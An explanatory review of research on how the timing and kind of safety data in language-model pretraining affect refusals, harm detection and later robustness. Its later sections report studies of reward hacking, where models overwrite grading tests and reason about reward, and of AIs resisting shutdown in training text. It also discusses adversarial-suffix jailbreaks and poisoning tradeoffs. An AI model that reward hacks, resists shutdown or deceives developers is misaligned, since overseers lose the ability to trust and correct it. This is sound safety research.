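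This may explain why adding mathematics problems at the end of training improved Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on a mathematics test but not the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that the larger model's final phase lasted only about three updates, at a learning rate already close to zero. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the larger model may also have had less left to learn from such problems.

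Changing the learning-rate schedule can reverse which data order is best. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs that held the amounts of computation and special data fixed. In the main setup, a model with 630 million weights trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and then on 21 billion more tokens, of which 10% to 48% were mathematics. If the learning rate fell throughout this second stage, the model learned mathematics better when the mathematics started early, mixed with web text, than when it all came at the end. If the rate was constant, the model learned mathematics best when it all came at the end. The lowest loss came from keeping the rate high after the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only over the last 10% to 40% of the period that contained mathematics. This held in all 19 sets of runs that varied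 when the decay began.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result from a less controlled comparison, in which the last tenth of training used a larger share of curated text. The curated text helped when the learning rate had stayed constant until then, but slightly lowered scores when the learning rate had been falling all along. Two experiments on late safety data could therefore get different results just because their learning rates fell at different times.

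### What early training leaves behind

Early data can influence a model even after the model has lost the ability it learned from that data. *Lost but not erased* (2026) studied speech models that trained on one language and then switched completely to another. The first language left lasting structure in the network that later learning could build on, even where no measurable skill remained. The paper proposes that this early structure is hard to change because later learning comes to depend on it.

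The same dependence can make some lessons harder to learn late. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) describes "critical learning periods", early stretches of training after which certain techniques bring little or no benefit. Liu and colleagues' finding that a large share of code helped early in training and did harm late would be consistent with this, but their learning rate was also lower by then. *Lost but not erased* argues that the order of experience alone can produce such effects, without any built-in loss of the ability to learn.

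A long pretraining run can also make a model easier to disrupt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, from different points in pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the 2.3-trillion-token version before instruction tuning, but afterward it was up to 3% worse on a test of instruction-following. They did not find this decline in a model with 7 billion weights, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. In much smaller models, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained.

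The learning rate was still falling between those two versions of OLMo-1B, so the later one differed in more than the length of its training. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay is largely responsible because it leaves the model in a sharper region, where the loss rises more steeply if the weights move. In four models of about a billion weights, they found that fine-tuning at a low learning rate preserved more general ability than fine-tuning at a high one, even when both reached the same loss on the fine-tuning data. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, support the link to decay with models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights, which adapted better to fine-tuning if the learning rate had stayed constant during pretraining.

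Learning-rate decay could therefore reduce in two ways what a model retains from safety data seen late in training, by shrinking the updates made on that data and by leaving the model more sensitive to any later training. These studies measured general ability, so it is still a conjecture that the second effect applies to refusals.

### Midtraining as a bridge

Data placed between pretraining and fine-tuning can reduce how much fine-tuning has to change the model. Liu and colleagues tested this with models of 70 million to 1 billion weights, each trained on 128 billion tokens. Partway through, they mixed one of five kinds of specialised text into the general web text, while a control model continued on web text alone. They then fine-tuned every model on the same tasks and measured the loss on the new task and on general web text, where a rise would indicate forgetting.

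Their reasoning starts from an upper limit on that rise:

forgetting ≤ −η × (agreement between the two gradients, summed over steps) + η × L × (starting loss on the new task − lowest possible loss)

L is a constant for how sharply the loss on general text can curve. The limit is low when the updates for the new task also suit general text, and when the model starts fine-tuning with a low loss on the new task. Midtraining on related text lowers that starting loss. The table shows results for the largest model.

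| Fine-tuning task | Specialised text in midtraining | Loss on the task | Loss on web text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | None | 2.174 | 3.075 |
| Python code | 20% code | 1.888 | 3.070 |
| School mathematics | None | 0.942 | 3.134 |
| School mathematics | 12% mathematics | 0.851 | 3.018 |
| Assistant conversations | None | 3.316 | 2.900 |
| Assistant conversations | 5% instructions | 3.316 | 2.900 |

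Midtraining helped much only when its text matched the fine-tuning task. Midtraining on code helped a lot with code but little with mathematics, and midtraining on instructions had no measurable effect on assistant conversations. The gains were largest where midtraining text had word patterns much closer to the fine-tuning task than web text did. In the smallest models, the correlation between this closeness and the improvement was 0.87. Refusals are written in ordinary English, so by this measure they may already be close enough to web text to need little midtraining. But word frequencies would hardly reflect the difference between a reply that helps with a crime and one that refuses in mostly the same words.

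The benefits also appeared at different times. In a model with 160 million parameters, trained with 20% code, the advantage on code appeared soon after the code entered training, at about 6,000 steps. The advantage in remembering web text appeared only after about 20,000 steps. By then the model had also seen more code, so this result does not separate the effect of training time from that of the amount of code.

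Liu and colleagues also tested whether keeping general text in the mix helps. For the model with 160 million weights, they compared training on 20% code, starting at 12.6 billion tokens, with switching completely to code at 83 billion. After fine-tuning on Python, the mixed version had a lower loss on code (2.134 against 2.219) and on web text (5.079 against 5.369). If both continued to the end of the run, the mixed version trained on only 23 billion tokens of code, compared with about 45 billion for the complete switch. It also started on code much earlier, at a higher learning rate, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

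The experiments in *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* separate these effects better because every mix contained the same total amount of mathematical text. Concentrating that text in a shorter final stretch, with less general text mixed in, generally raised the loss on web text, whether the learning rate was falling or constant. Keeping general text in the mix therefore protected general ability in both cases, but its effect on learning the mathematics depended on the learning rate schedule.

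### How recently the model learned something

A model's internal activations also carry information about when it learned a fact. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on six sets of questions about famous people, one set after another. They replaced the names with random strings so the model could not rely on pretraining. Then they trained probes, simple classifiers that take the model's activations as input, to distinguish people in the first set from people in the last. The probes were about 90% accurate, including on people left out of the probes' training.

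Retraining the model on an earlier set moved that set to the "most recent" end of the scale. Training on a set for 15 epochs instead of five had a similar but smaller effect, so repetition and recency have partly similar effects. Repetition was not necessary, though, since single passes over five times as many distinct examples gave the same probe accuracy.

The marks were also hard to remove. After 30 further epochs on all six sets shuffled together, probes could still distinguish the first set from the last 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With additional fine-tuning, the model could report the stage at which it had learned about a person with about 80% accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that this could affect how models handle conflicting information. It is unknown whether models use the signal without being trained to. If they do, they might still distinguish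 safety training added at the end from everything they learned before, even after the developer mixes the two.

### Predictions for safety data

Each mechanism gives a different reason to place safety data early, late or throughout a training stage.

| Mechanism | Early | Late | Throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Fades most by the end | Strongest at the end of the stage | Later examples restore what fades |
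| Falling learning rate | Large updates | Small updates, unless the rate stays high | Large updates at first, small ones later |
| Early foundations | Later learning builds on it | Little later learning builds on it | Later learning builds on the first examples |
| Bridging | Helps if enough survives until post-training | Shortens the path to safety tuning, best when mixed with general text | Does the same, at a lower concentration |

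Every row includes a reason to spread the data throughout training, but with a fixed number of examples, spreading them leaves fewer at any one point. If a short early period is decisive, concentrating the data there would work better. If fading is the main problem, placing the data late should work best, as long as the learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn from it. An attacker choosing where to put poisoned examples faces the same tradeoff.

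The measured effect of data order may also depend on when researchers test the model. If they test it right after pretraining, the effect of data from the end of pretraining has had little time to fade. But the model still has to go through post-training and perhaps a customer's fine-tuning, which can erode refusals. Early data could seem useless in a test at that point and still matter later. For example, two models might refuse equally often at the end of pretraining, but one might need fewer examples to learn reliable refusals, or keep them longer under benign fine-tuning, because it was trained on safety-relevant data early.

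## Starting safety data early or late in pretraining

Adding refusals to pretraining is worthwhile only if the model gains something that safety training at the end would not give it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) looked for such a gain by building several kinds of safety data and using them from the first token. Sam and colleagues, a group with several of the same members, then introduced the same data at different points in the run. The best start time depended on how the finished model generates text. Later starts also meant less safety data, so it is hard to attribute the differences to timing alone.

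### Rewriting, refusals and tags

Maini and colleagues gave each web document a harm score from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They ran two classifiers and kept the higher score, accepting some false alarms to miss less of the harmful text. In one false alarm, a language model they tried gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, listing self-harm and radiation exposure as reasons.

A language model then rewrote the documents that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. It used twelve styles, from podcasts to classroom lectures. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The rewritten text totaled about 100 billion tokens.

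The researchers took harmful requests from documents that scored 4 or 5 and used them to create a set of refusal dialogues. To add variety, they often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. They also had a model turn these dialogues into what they call moral education, short educational articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

The last intervention keeps harmful text and tags it. The researchers inserted a special marker at random positions in harmful passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. The model learns to predict this marker like any other token. In a harmful passage, the marker comes next about 5% of the time. If the model estimates a probability q that a passage is harmful, its best prediction for the marker is therefore about 0.05 × q, so the marker's probability works as a built-in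 harm detector.

A decoding method called SafeBeam uses that detector while the model writes. Ordinary beam search builds several candidate responses in parallel, token by token. SafeBeam also checks how likely the marker would be after each candidate, discards the half with the highest marker probabilities, and keeps the most likely of the rest. Suppose a request for help with a burglary has four candidate replies with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and marker probabilities of 0.04, 0.03, 0.004 and 0.001. SafeBeam drops the first two, which ordinary sampling would choose 70% of the time. SafeBeam only ranks candidates against each other, so it can't prevent a harmful reply when all of them are harmful.

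### What each intervention added

Maini and colleagues tested these interventions in models with 1.7 billion weights. Right after pretraining, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained one 11%. All the models then went through the same instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on user requests), about 10% of which was refusal training. Attack success fell close to zero for all of them, so a test at this stage would have shown almost no benefit from the pretraining data. The difference returned after fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, when attack success was 38.8% for the ordinary model and 8.4% for the safety-pretrained model with SafeBeam.

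The table shows how the result changed as the researchers added each kind of data to the ones before it. They measured attack success after the mathematics fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Average on nine capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| All web text, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not given |
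| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Removing harmful text without replacing it made the model less safe. The researchers suggest that a model that isn't trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding moral education lowered attack success by 5.1 percentage points, less than the refusal dialogues (8.5) or the rewritten text (10.2), although the researchers describe it as the largest gain. Each type of data was added to the previous ones, increasing the total amount of safety data, so the table can't show what moral education would do alone or whether adding more refusals instead would have worked as well.

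The remaining drop, from 20.0% to 8.4%, came with the tags and SafeBeam, so it depends on whoever runs the model choosing that decoding method.

General ability hardly changed on average, but the school mathematics score fell from 7.0% to 4.7% with the full set of data. Safety pretraining did not increase refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics.

In a smaller experiment, Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during instruction tuning. Attack success after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 30%, compared with about 8% when the tags were in pretraining. They conclude that harmful behaviour learned in pretraining survives later correction. But the model with late tags was also trained on far fewer of them, and its pretraining was ordinary, apparently without the rewritten text and refusals. Another smaller experiment varied the density of the tags, and a rate of 5%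 gave lower attack success than either 3% or 10%.

### Four start times

Sam and colleagues used the same 1.7-billion-parameter design and trained each model on 600 billion tokens. Before the safety data started, each model trained only on text with a harm score of 0. From then until the end of the run, it trained on a mix that included the rewritten text, the refusals and the tagged harmful passages.

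| Start of safety data | Safe-only text first | Mix containing safety data |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion tokens |
| 20% | 120 billion tokens | 480 billion |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion |
| Never | 600 billion | None |

The "never" model was trained on no text that the classifiers scored as harmful, unlike an ordinary language model. It corresponds to the filtered model in the earlier ablation, which did worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text, so it is an easier baseline to beat than ordinary pretraining.

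Each run took 32 high-end processors about a week, and it seems each start time was tested in only one run. The error ranges for attack success cover five rounds of sampling from the same model, so they don't include variation between pretraining runs with different random seeds. Small differences between start times therefore deserve little weight.

The researchers tested every model with SafeBeam and with ordinary sampling, which draws each token at random from the most likely candidates. The table lists the start time that gave the best result on each test.

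| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| Adversarial suffixes | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |
| Over-refusal | 0% or 20%, slightly | Later starts, slightly |

The researchers tested each base model straight after pretraining by giving it the beginning of a harmful text and checking whether it continued. The attack success rates in their chart are no higher than 35%. With ordinary sampling, the safest models were those that began training on safety data partway through pretraining.

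The start times ranked in the same order after instruction tuning, which included refusals for every model. But the differences between them were at most a few percentage points on four standard sets of harmful requests, since the chart runs only to 6%.

Benign fine-tuning on one epoch of school mathematics made the differences between start times much larger, which Sam and colleagues describe as their clearest result. Starting safety data 20% of the way through pretraining gave the lowest attack success under ordinary sampling, and starting at 0% also did well. Starting at 60% was competitive before the fine-tuning but less so after it, which suggests that a longer period of safety data made the behaviour harder to erase.

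*Over-refusal.* On everyday instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, models that started safety data at 0% or 20% of pretraining complied slightly more often under ordinary sampling. Under SafeBeam, models with early starts refused slightly more often, but a larger share of their remaining answers were helpful. The SafeBeam refusal count also included responses that stopped because the model produced the harm marker, which a company could replace with a standard refusal message.

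*Capabilities.* Start time made little difference to scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, though earlier starts did slightly better on average. Sam and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the rewritten text. If they are right, part of the advantage of an early start is unrelated to safety and comes from training on more well-written text.

The researchers trained probes on the models' activations to separate safe from unsafe web text, using 500 examples of each. The probes worked best on models that started safety data early. This effect was slight without tags in the pretraining data and stronger with them, as expected, since a model must make the same distinction to predict the tags. Good separation means that the information is present in the activations, but the model may not act on it. With tags, the model that started at 0% had the cleanest separation but was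 not the safest under ordinary sampling.

An early version of the paper said that starting safety data earlier in pretraining was generally more robust. The revised discussion says that the best timing depends on the setting, which fits the results better.

### Why the two decoding methods disagree

Sam and colleagues offer a hypothesis for each method. Under ordinary sampling, a model may benefit from learning general language and facts before it trains on safety data. If it sees refusals before it understands much of what people are asking, it could learn shallow cues, such as avoiding certain words, whereas a model that already understands language well might connect refusals to the meaning of a request. SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between harmful text and the marker, and the model gets more practice with that link if it starts learning it earlier.

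A simpler possible explanation is the amount of tagged text each model saw, in which case the order of learning need not matter. The tagged passages are still harmful text, and the model trains on their words as well as on the markers, so an earlier start gives it more practice at both writing harmful text and detecting it. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the model's ability to detect harmful text, so the extra practice at writing it could make a 0% start look worse than a 20% start. SafeBeam does use that ability, and could gain more from better detection than it loses from the extra practice at writing harmful text. The published results don't settle which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

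Neither explanation predicts the result for adversarial suffixes. A program spent 500 steps on each model, searching for a suffix that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure". Under SafeBeam, models that started safety data at 20% or 60% of pretraining resisted much better than the model that started at 0%, and also better than the model that never saw safety data. Sam and colleagues call this surprising. A detector trained for longer should have helped the 0% model here too.

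The attack is a poor test of SafeBeam, though, because the program searches for a string that makes "Sure" likely, without also searching for one that makes the marker less likely. An attacker who knew about the marker could search for a string that does both. The ranking of start times might change under that attack, so this exception is a weak reason to prefer a late start.

### Timing, amount and exposure to harm

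Moving the start from 0% to 60% of pretraining changed three things at once. The model saw the safety data later, it saw 240 billion tokens of the mix instead of 600 billion, and it encountered harmful material later and in a smaller total amount. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of safety data, but that result is consistent with a moderate amount being best. The tag experiment in *Safety Pretraining* gives this idea some support, because a moderate density of tags worked best there with no change in timing.

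The experiment also doesn't test whether the effects of early safety data last without later exposure, because every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. It compares longer and shorter exposure that end at the same point.

A cleaner test would give every model the same 240 billion tokens of the mixed text, placed in the first, middle or last part of the run, with safe text everywhere else. Until someone runs that test, the 20% result is best treated as practical advice for this recipe. A developer who uses these interventions with ordinary sampling can train on safe text for the first 120 billion tokens without losing robustness, and may gain some. Any gain could come from the delay itself, the smaller dose or the smaller amount of harmful text.

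### Feedback from the start or added late

An older study, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023), found a clear advantage in starting at the beginning of pretraining. The researchers trained models of 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens. The "preferences" came from automatic scorers, which rated each sentence for toxicity or personal information, or each line of Python code for breaches of a style guide. In the method that worked best overall, conditional training, the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of every segment according to its score. The model still learned from the bad text, but it generated text starting from the "good" marker. This lowered the average toxicity score of its output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The harm tags in *Safety Pretraining* extend the same idea.

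For the comparison with late feedback, Korbak and colleagues trained models without markers on the first 50% or 90% of the tokens, then added feedback for the rest. The table shows how much personal information the models produced, in detected items per character.

| Feedback during | Tokens with feedback | Personal information |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| The last half | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
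| The last tenth | About 0.3 billion | 0.0023 |

The models trained with feedback throughout pretraining were also more robust to prompts that another language model wrote to provoke bad output. On personal information, the model with feedback throughout took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a model with late feedback reached after one.

Korbak and colleagues reset the learning rate when the late feedback began, so small updates at the end of a schedule can't explain the difference. The amount of feedback could explain it, since it fell by half and then by about nine tenths, and they conclude that alignment is closely tied to the quantity of feedback. The experiment is good evidence for using such a signal throughout a run if it is easy to produce, but it doesn't show that a given amount of feedback works better early.

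The data used before the safety signal was introduced may also explain why a delay hurt in this study and sometimes helped in the later one. Korbak and colleagues' models first learned from toxic sentences and private details with no warning attached, and then had to unlearn the habit of producing them. Sam and colleagues used safe text during the delay, so their models had less to unlearn. A developer who delays safety data while training on ordinary web text is closer to Korbak and colleagues' setup, and may not get the benefit of starting at 20%.

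### Matching the amount

Minder and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal doses by giving their early and late models the same first-person comments about values. They showed the late model the annotated documents a second time but computed the loss only on the comments, so both models trained on the same tokens.

Position still mattered, with the late model doing better on some behaviours and the early model on others. The late model resisted jailbreaks better, which the researchers tentatively attribute to recent exposure strengthening the refusals learned in post-training. The early model followed the written list of values more closely. In moral dilemmas it gave the highest priority to truthfulness and justice, while models without early comments put learning and creativity first. It also chose risky options less often than the late model. The difference was about 4 percentage points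 for models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for models with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens. Because model size and training length increased together, it isn't clear which widened the gap.

This is better evidence that position matters than the comparison of start times. However, the late comments arrived while the learning rate was falling, so weaker updates may partly explain their weaker effect on values. The result is also a reason not to treat "safety" as one quantity with one best position. Tice and colleagues tested base models and found that late insertion worked best for another kind of data, stories about AI.

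*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests whether pretraining on safety reflections, which are short assessments of whether a text is safe, adds anything to good post-training. It compares models that learned to write reflections only in post-training with models that learned to do so in both stages. The share of unsafe responses that models recognised was more than 10 percentage points higher when pretraining included reflections. Both versions stayed safe under benign fine-tuning. Under adversarial fine-tuning, which deliberately trains a model towards harmful behaviour, reflections learned only in post-training soon disappeared, while those learned in both stages lasted longer.

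The models trained in both stages also saw more reflections overall, so the benefit could come from the larger dose. The benign fine-tuning result still differs from that of Maini and colleagues, whose ordinary model lost most of its safety after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Post-training alone can evidently produce behaviour that survives harmless fine-tuning, at least with some methods. The case for early safety data is therefore stronger when a developer expects deliberate tampering, as with models whose weights anyone can download, than when customers will only adapt the model to ordinary work.

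### Toxic text and dangerous knowledge

Safe-only pretraining did badly in Maini and colleagues' ablation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied one possible reason by varying the amount of toxic text in pretraining. Models trained on more toxic text were better at recognising toxic language, and their internal representation of toxicity was less entangled with other features. They produced more toxic output at first, but detoxification techniques worked better on them.

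As a simplified example of why entanglement matters, suppose a model represents toxicity as one direction in its activations and frank discussion of racism as another, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. A correction that removes one unit of toxicity also removes 0.6 units of the ability to discuss racism. If the cosine is 0.1, it removes only 0.1 units, so a developer can apply a much stronger correction before the model loses something useful. If a model has rarely seen toxic text, its training has put little pressure on it to separate the two directions.

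Li and colleagues report signs that toxicity becomes harder to steer again when the training data contains too much toxic text, and they leave finding the best amount for future work. Their experiment varies the amount of toxic text but doesn't test whether it should come early or late.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that filtering material related to biological risks out of the pretraining data made models with openly available weights resistant to later tampering. This is compatible with the previous finding, though the two appear to conflict, because it concerns what a model knows rather than how it behaves.

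Removing toxic documents from pretraining leaves most of a model's ability to produce toxic text in place. A model that has learned English from clean text still knows most of the words in an insult, and a little fine-tuning or a clever prompt can get it to combine them. The removal also deprives the model of examples that would help it recognise and avoid toxicity. A laboratory procedure for growing a pathogen, by contrast, consists of specific facts that a model can't work out from everyday prose. If those facts never appeared in pretraining, an attacker who removes the model's refusals gains little, and still has to find the missing material and teach it to the model.

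Attack success, the usual measure of safety, can hide this difference because it generally counts compliance. If a filtered model agreed to explain how to grow a pathogen but gave useless instructions, a judge looking for compliance could score the attack as successful, even though the model would look safe on a test of biological knowledge. The filters also differ in breadth. Maini and colleagues removed everything with a harm score above 0, from harassment to fraud. O'Brien and colleagues targeted one technical field, and a model can lose the dangerous facts in that field while still learning a great deal about people behaving badly.

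Filtering can also harm a model's general ability, which is another reason to keep a filter narrow. In experiments by Korbak and colleagues, filtering was among the best methods for reducing unwanted output, but on two of the three tasks it harmed general ability more than any other method. They kept the number of training tokens fixed by repeating the documents that passed the filter, so the harm could have come from the repetition as well as from the loss of variety in the data.

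A developer could combine the approaches by filtering out a narrow set of dangerous technical facts and keeping toxic or violent text with context, refusals or tags. The filtering would need to come first, because the rewriting in *Safety Pretraining* deliberately preserves the information in a harmful document and changes only its framing. That suits a page about a lynching, but rewriting instructions for growing a pathogen would put back the knowledge that the filter is meant to keep out. Sam and colleagues say that their method would probably need further work to handle bioweapons and cybersecurity.

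## Adding text about AI behaviour to pretraining

Refusals and harm tags affect how a model handles dangerous subjects. A developer can also add text about AI systems. A model prompted with "You are an AI assistant" predicts what an AI assistant would do next. Its training data on that subject includes science fiction about murderous computers, news of chatbots misbehaving and research on how AI could deceive its developers. Changing this text might therefore change how the model acts.

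### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Alexander Turner (2025) proposed in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* that training a powerful model to predict text about powerful models with bad goals makes that model more likely to adopt bad goals. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Because language models are pretrained to predict the next token, adding text about how AIs behave should change the behaviour they predict for an AI. Suppose the training data contains 100 scenes in which an AI learns that its developers will shut it down, and the AI resists in 70 of them. A model that had learned nothing else about such scenes would minimise its loss by giving resistance a probability of 70%. Deleting half of the 70 would lower this to 35/65, or about 54%. Adding 600 scenes in which the AI accepts the shutdown would instead lower it to 70/700, or 10%. Adding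 good examples can do more than removing bad ones, because a developer can write as many good ones as needed.

Tice and colleagues call the result an alignment prior, meaning the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when a prompt tells it to act as a particular character. The hypothesis also requires the model to apply what it learned about AI systems in general to its own role. Earlier research had found that models can do something like this. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes it as out-of-context reasoning, in which facts from training change a model's behaviour even though the prompt doesn't mention them. For instance, a model trained on articles about a chatbot that always replies in German might do so itself when told that it is that chatbot, even if the articles contain no German.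 Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Meinke and Evans, who found that training on plain statements could change a model's behaviour to match what the statements implied.

Some readers of Turner's post objected that a capable AI would work out the uses of deception without reading stories about it. Turner replied that the hypothesis is about what a model tends to do, and that a model can know about deception without being inclined to deceive. Another objection was that developers want AI to help with alignment research, which requires knowing how alignment fails. This objection applies to filtering but not to adding good examples. Turner added a disclaimer that people worried about AI should keep publishing, and that developers should change the training instead. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes Turner calling the idea "pretty hypothetical".

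### Documents about reward hacking

Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether descriptions of reward hacking alone could change a model's behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the test that grades a program. The researchers had a language model write two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude, one saying that Claude never reward hacks and the other saying that it always does when it gets the chance. Neither set shows any examples of reward hacking, and both use the related vocabulary about equally often, so a difference between models trained on the two sets should come mainly from what the documents claim.

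The researchers took pretrained models, trained them on each set for three epochs, then gave them office-style tasks with an incentive to cheat. The table shows results for the largest model in an internal series and for the base version of Claude Haiku, a smaller model.

| Share of responses with | Model | Before | After "never hacks" | After "always hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Largest | 4.7% | 3.5% | 9.1% |
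| Reward hacking | Haiku | 4.1% | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Reasoning about reward | Largest | 0.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Reasoning about reward | Haiku | 0.1% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

Two models did not fit this pattern. One large model did not hack more after the "always hacks" documents, for reasons the researchers could not identify, and the smallest model did not hack less after the "never hacks" ones. Although the "never hacks" documents were written to discourage hacking, they also made models reason about reward slightly more often, probably because some included the argument that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward.

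Repetition probably contributed little, because most of the change came in the first 59 million tokens of training, before the end of the first pass over either set. The "never hacks" set contained 92.3 million tokens and the "always hacks" set 149.9 million.

Hu and colleagues then tested whether the effect survived post-training. After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of an answer, Haiku trained on the "always hacks" documents tried to overwrite the grading test in 0.09% of coding tasks, compared with 0.02% for Haiku without documents. More realistic post-training reduced this tampering to about zero. It also removed the increase in deception, except in one version where deceptive reasoning remained at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Smaller effects on reward hacking and flattery sometimes survived, more often after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

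Another experiment suggests that the documents can have an effect that testing after fine-tuning does not reveal. Supervised fine-tuning for helpfulness made reasoning about reward rare in every model. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on tasks whose grader also accepted hacks. All the models began to hack more, but reasoning about reward increased much more in those trained on the "always hacks" documents.

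The researchers describe this work as preliminary. Training on either set of documents also made the models somewhat less capable. The models saw the documents all together at the end of pretraining, which makes the documents' claims far more prominent than they would be among trillions of tokens of web text. Turner had wanted a test with such text scattered through the pretraining data.

### Four versions of one pretraining run

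Tice and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the material about AI in the training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. Each model cost about $35,000 to train.

The unfiltered model trained on the original text. For the filtered model, the researchers removed any document containing a term such as "HAL 9000" or "large language model", and any that mentioned both an intelligent machine and a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of the remaining text. Based on estimates by Muennighoff and colleagues, repeating so little text should hardly matter. But the filter was deliberately broad, so the filtered model also missed some text unrelated to AI.

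The other two models were trained on unfiltered text with synthetic documents added to both stages, at about 1% of the mix. Each got 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, about misaligned AIs for one model and aligned AIs for the other. In a typical document about an aligned AI, the AI considers a tempting bad action and rejects it for reasons given in the text.

The table gives each base model's misalignment rate on the questions that the synthetic documents matched and on the held-out textbook questions.

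| Model | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate on both sets of questions, which suggests that ordinary web text about AI makes a model's choices somewhat worse. The added misaligned documents provide weaker evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, because they raised the rate by only six points on the matched questions and not at all on the held-out ones. The aligned documents had by far the largest effect. O'Brien, a co-author of the paper, later wrote that the team did not make filtering a central recommendation because it had helped so much less than adding positive text. Combining filtering with aligned documents lowered the base model's rate on matched questions to 4%, but this extra benefit largely disappeared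 after post-training.

The 6% on held-out questions shows that the model learned more than the right answers to particular questions. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions, and in most of them one option leaves humans informed and in control while the other gives the AI more freedom or secrecy. The model may have done well on both sets just by learning to pick the more deferential option.

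The effect was narrower on personality questionnaires, which differ more from the documents. Training on the aligned documents lowered base models' scores for manipulativeness and psychopathy but hardly changed their scores for broader traits such as extraversion. Post-training then removed most of the differences.

The kind of document also mattered more than the number of tokens. In a separate comparison, the researchers added one of three kinds of text during midtraining: 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion; 346 million tokens of stories about a virtuous character identified by a new token; or about 500 million tokens of the targeted documents. Models trained on the rewritten fiction or the character stories did much worse than those trained on the targeted documents. The researchers suggest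 this is because novels devote most of their words to plot and scenery, so they contain far fewer descriptions of what the AI does. The targeted documents also resembled the test questions more closely, which could also explain the difference, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Throughout, in midtraining or at the end

Tice and colleagues tested timing by training more models with synthetic documents included only in midtraining, or only in an extra stage of one billion tokens after it. They describe that stage as the final 1% of training, although one billion tokens is closer to 0.2% of the whole run. The table shows misalignment rates on the matched questions before and after post-training.

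| Documents added | Tokens of documents | Share of the mix | Aligned: before | Aligned: after | Misaligned: before | Misaligned: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 1% | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Final stage only | 0.5 billion | 50% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

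In the base models, documents added later in training had a larger effect in both directions, even though there were far fewer of them. The model trained on them throughout changed least, so a shortage of documents can't explain the difference. The ordering was the same on the held-out questions. This is good evidence that position or concentration matters, and that a developer can get most of the effect on a base model with relatively few documents added late in training.

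The comparison between midtraining and the final stage is the cleaner one because both used the same documents. Each stage also started at the same peak learning rate, 0.000225, and lowered it to zero, so small updates did not weaken the effect of the final documents, as they usually do with late data.

The batch sizes were also equal, so the documents had about the same total weight in the updates of both stages. But they made up a much smaller share of the text in midtraining, and the other text could overwrite their effect. The final stage lasted only about 240 updates. Its larger effect could come from the documents' recency, their concentration, or both.

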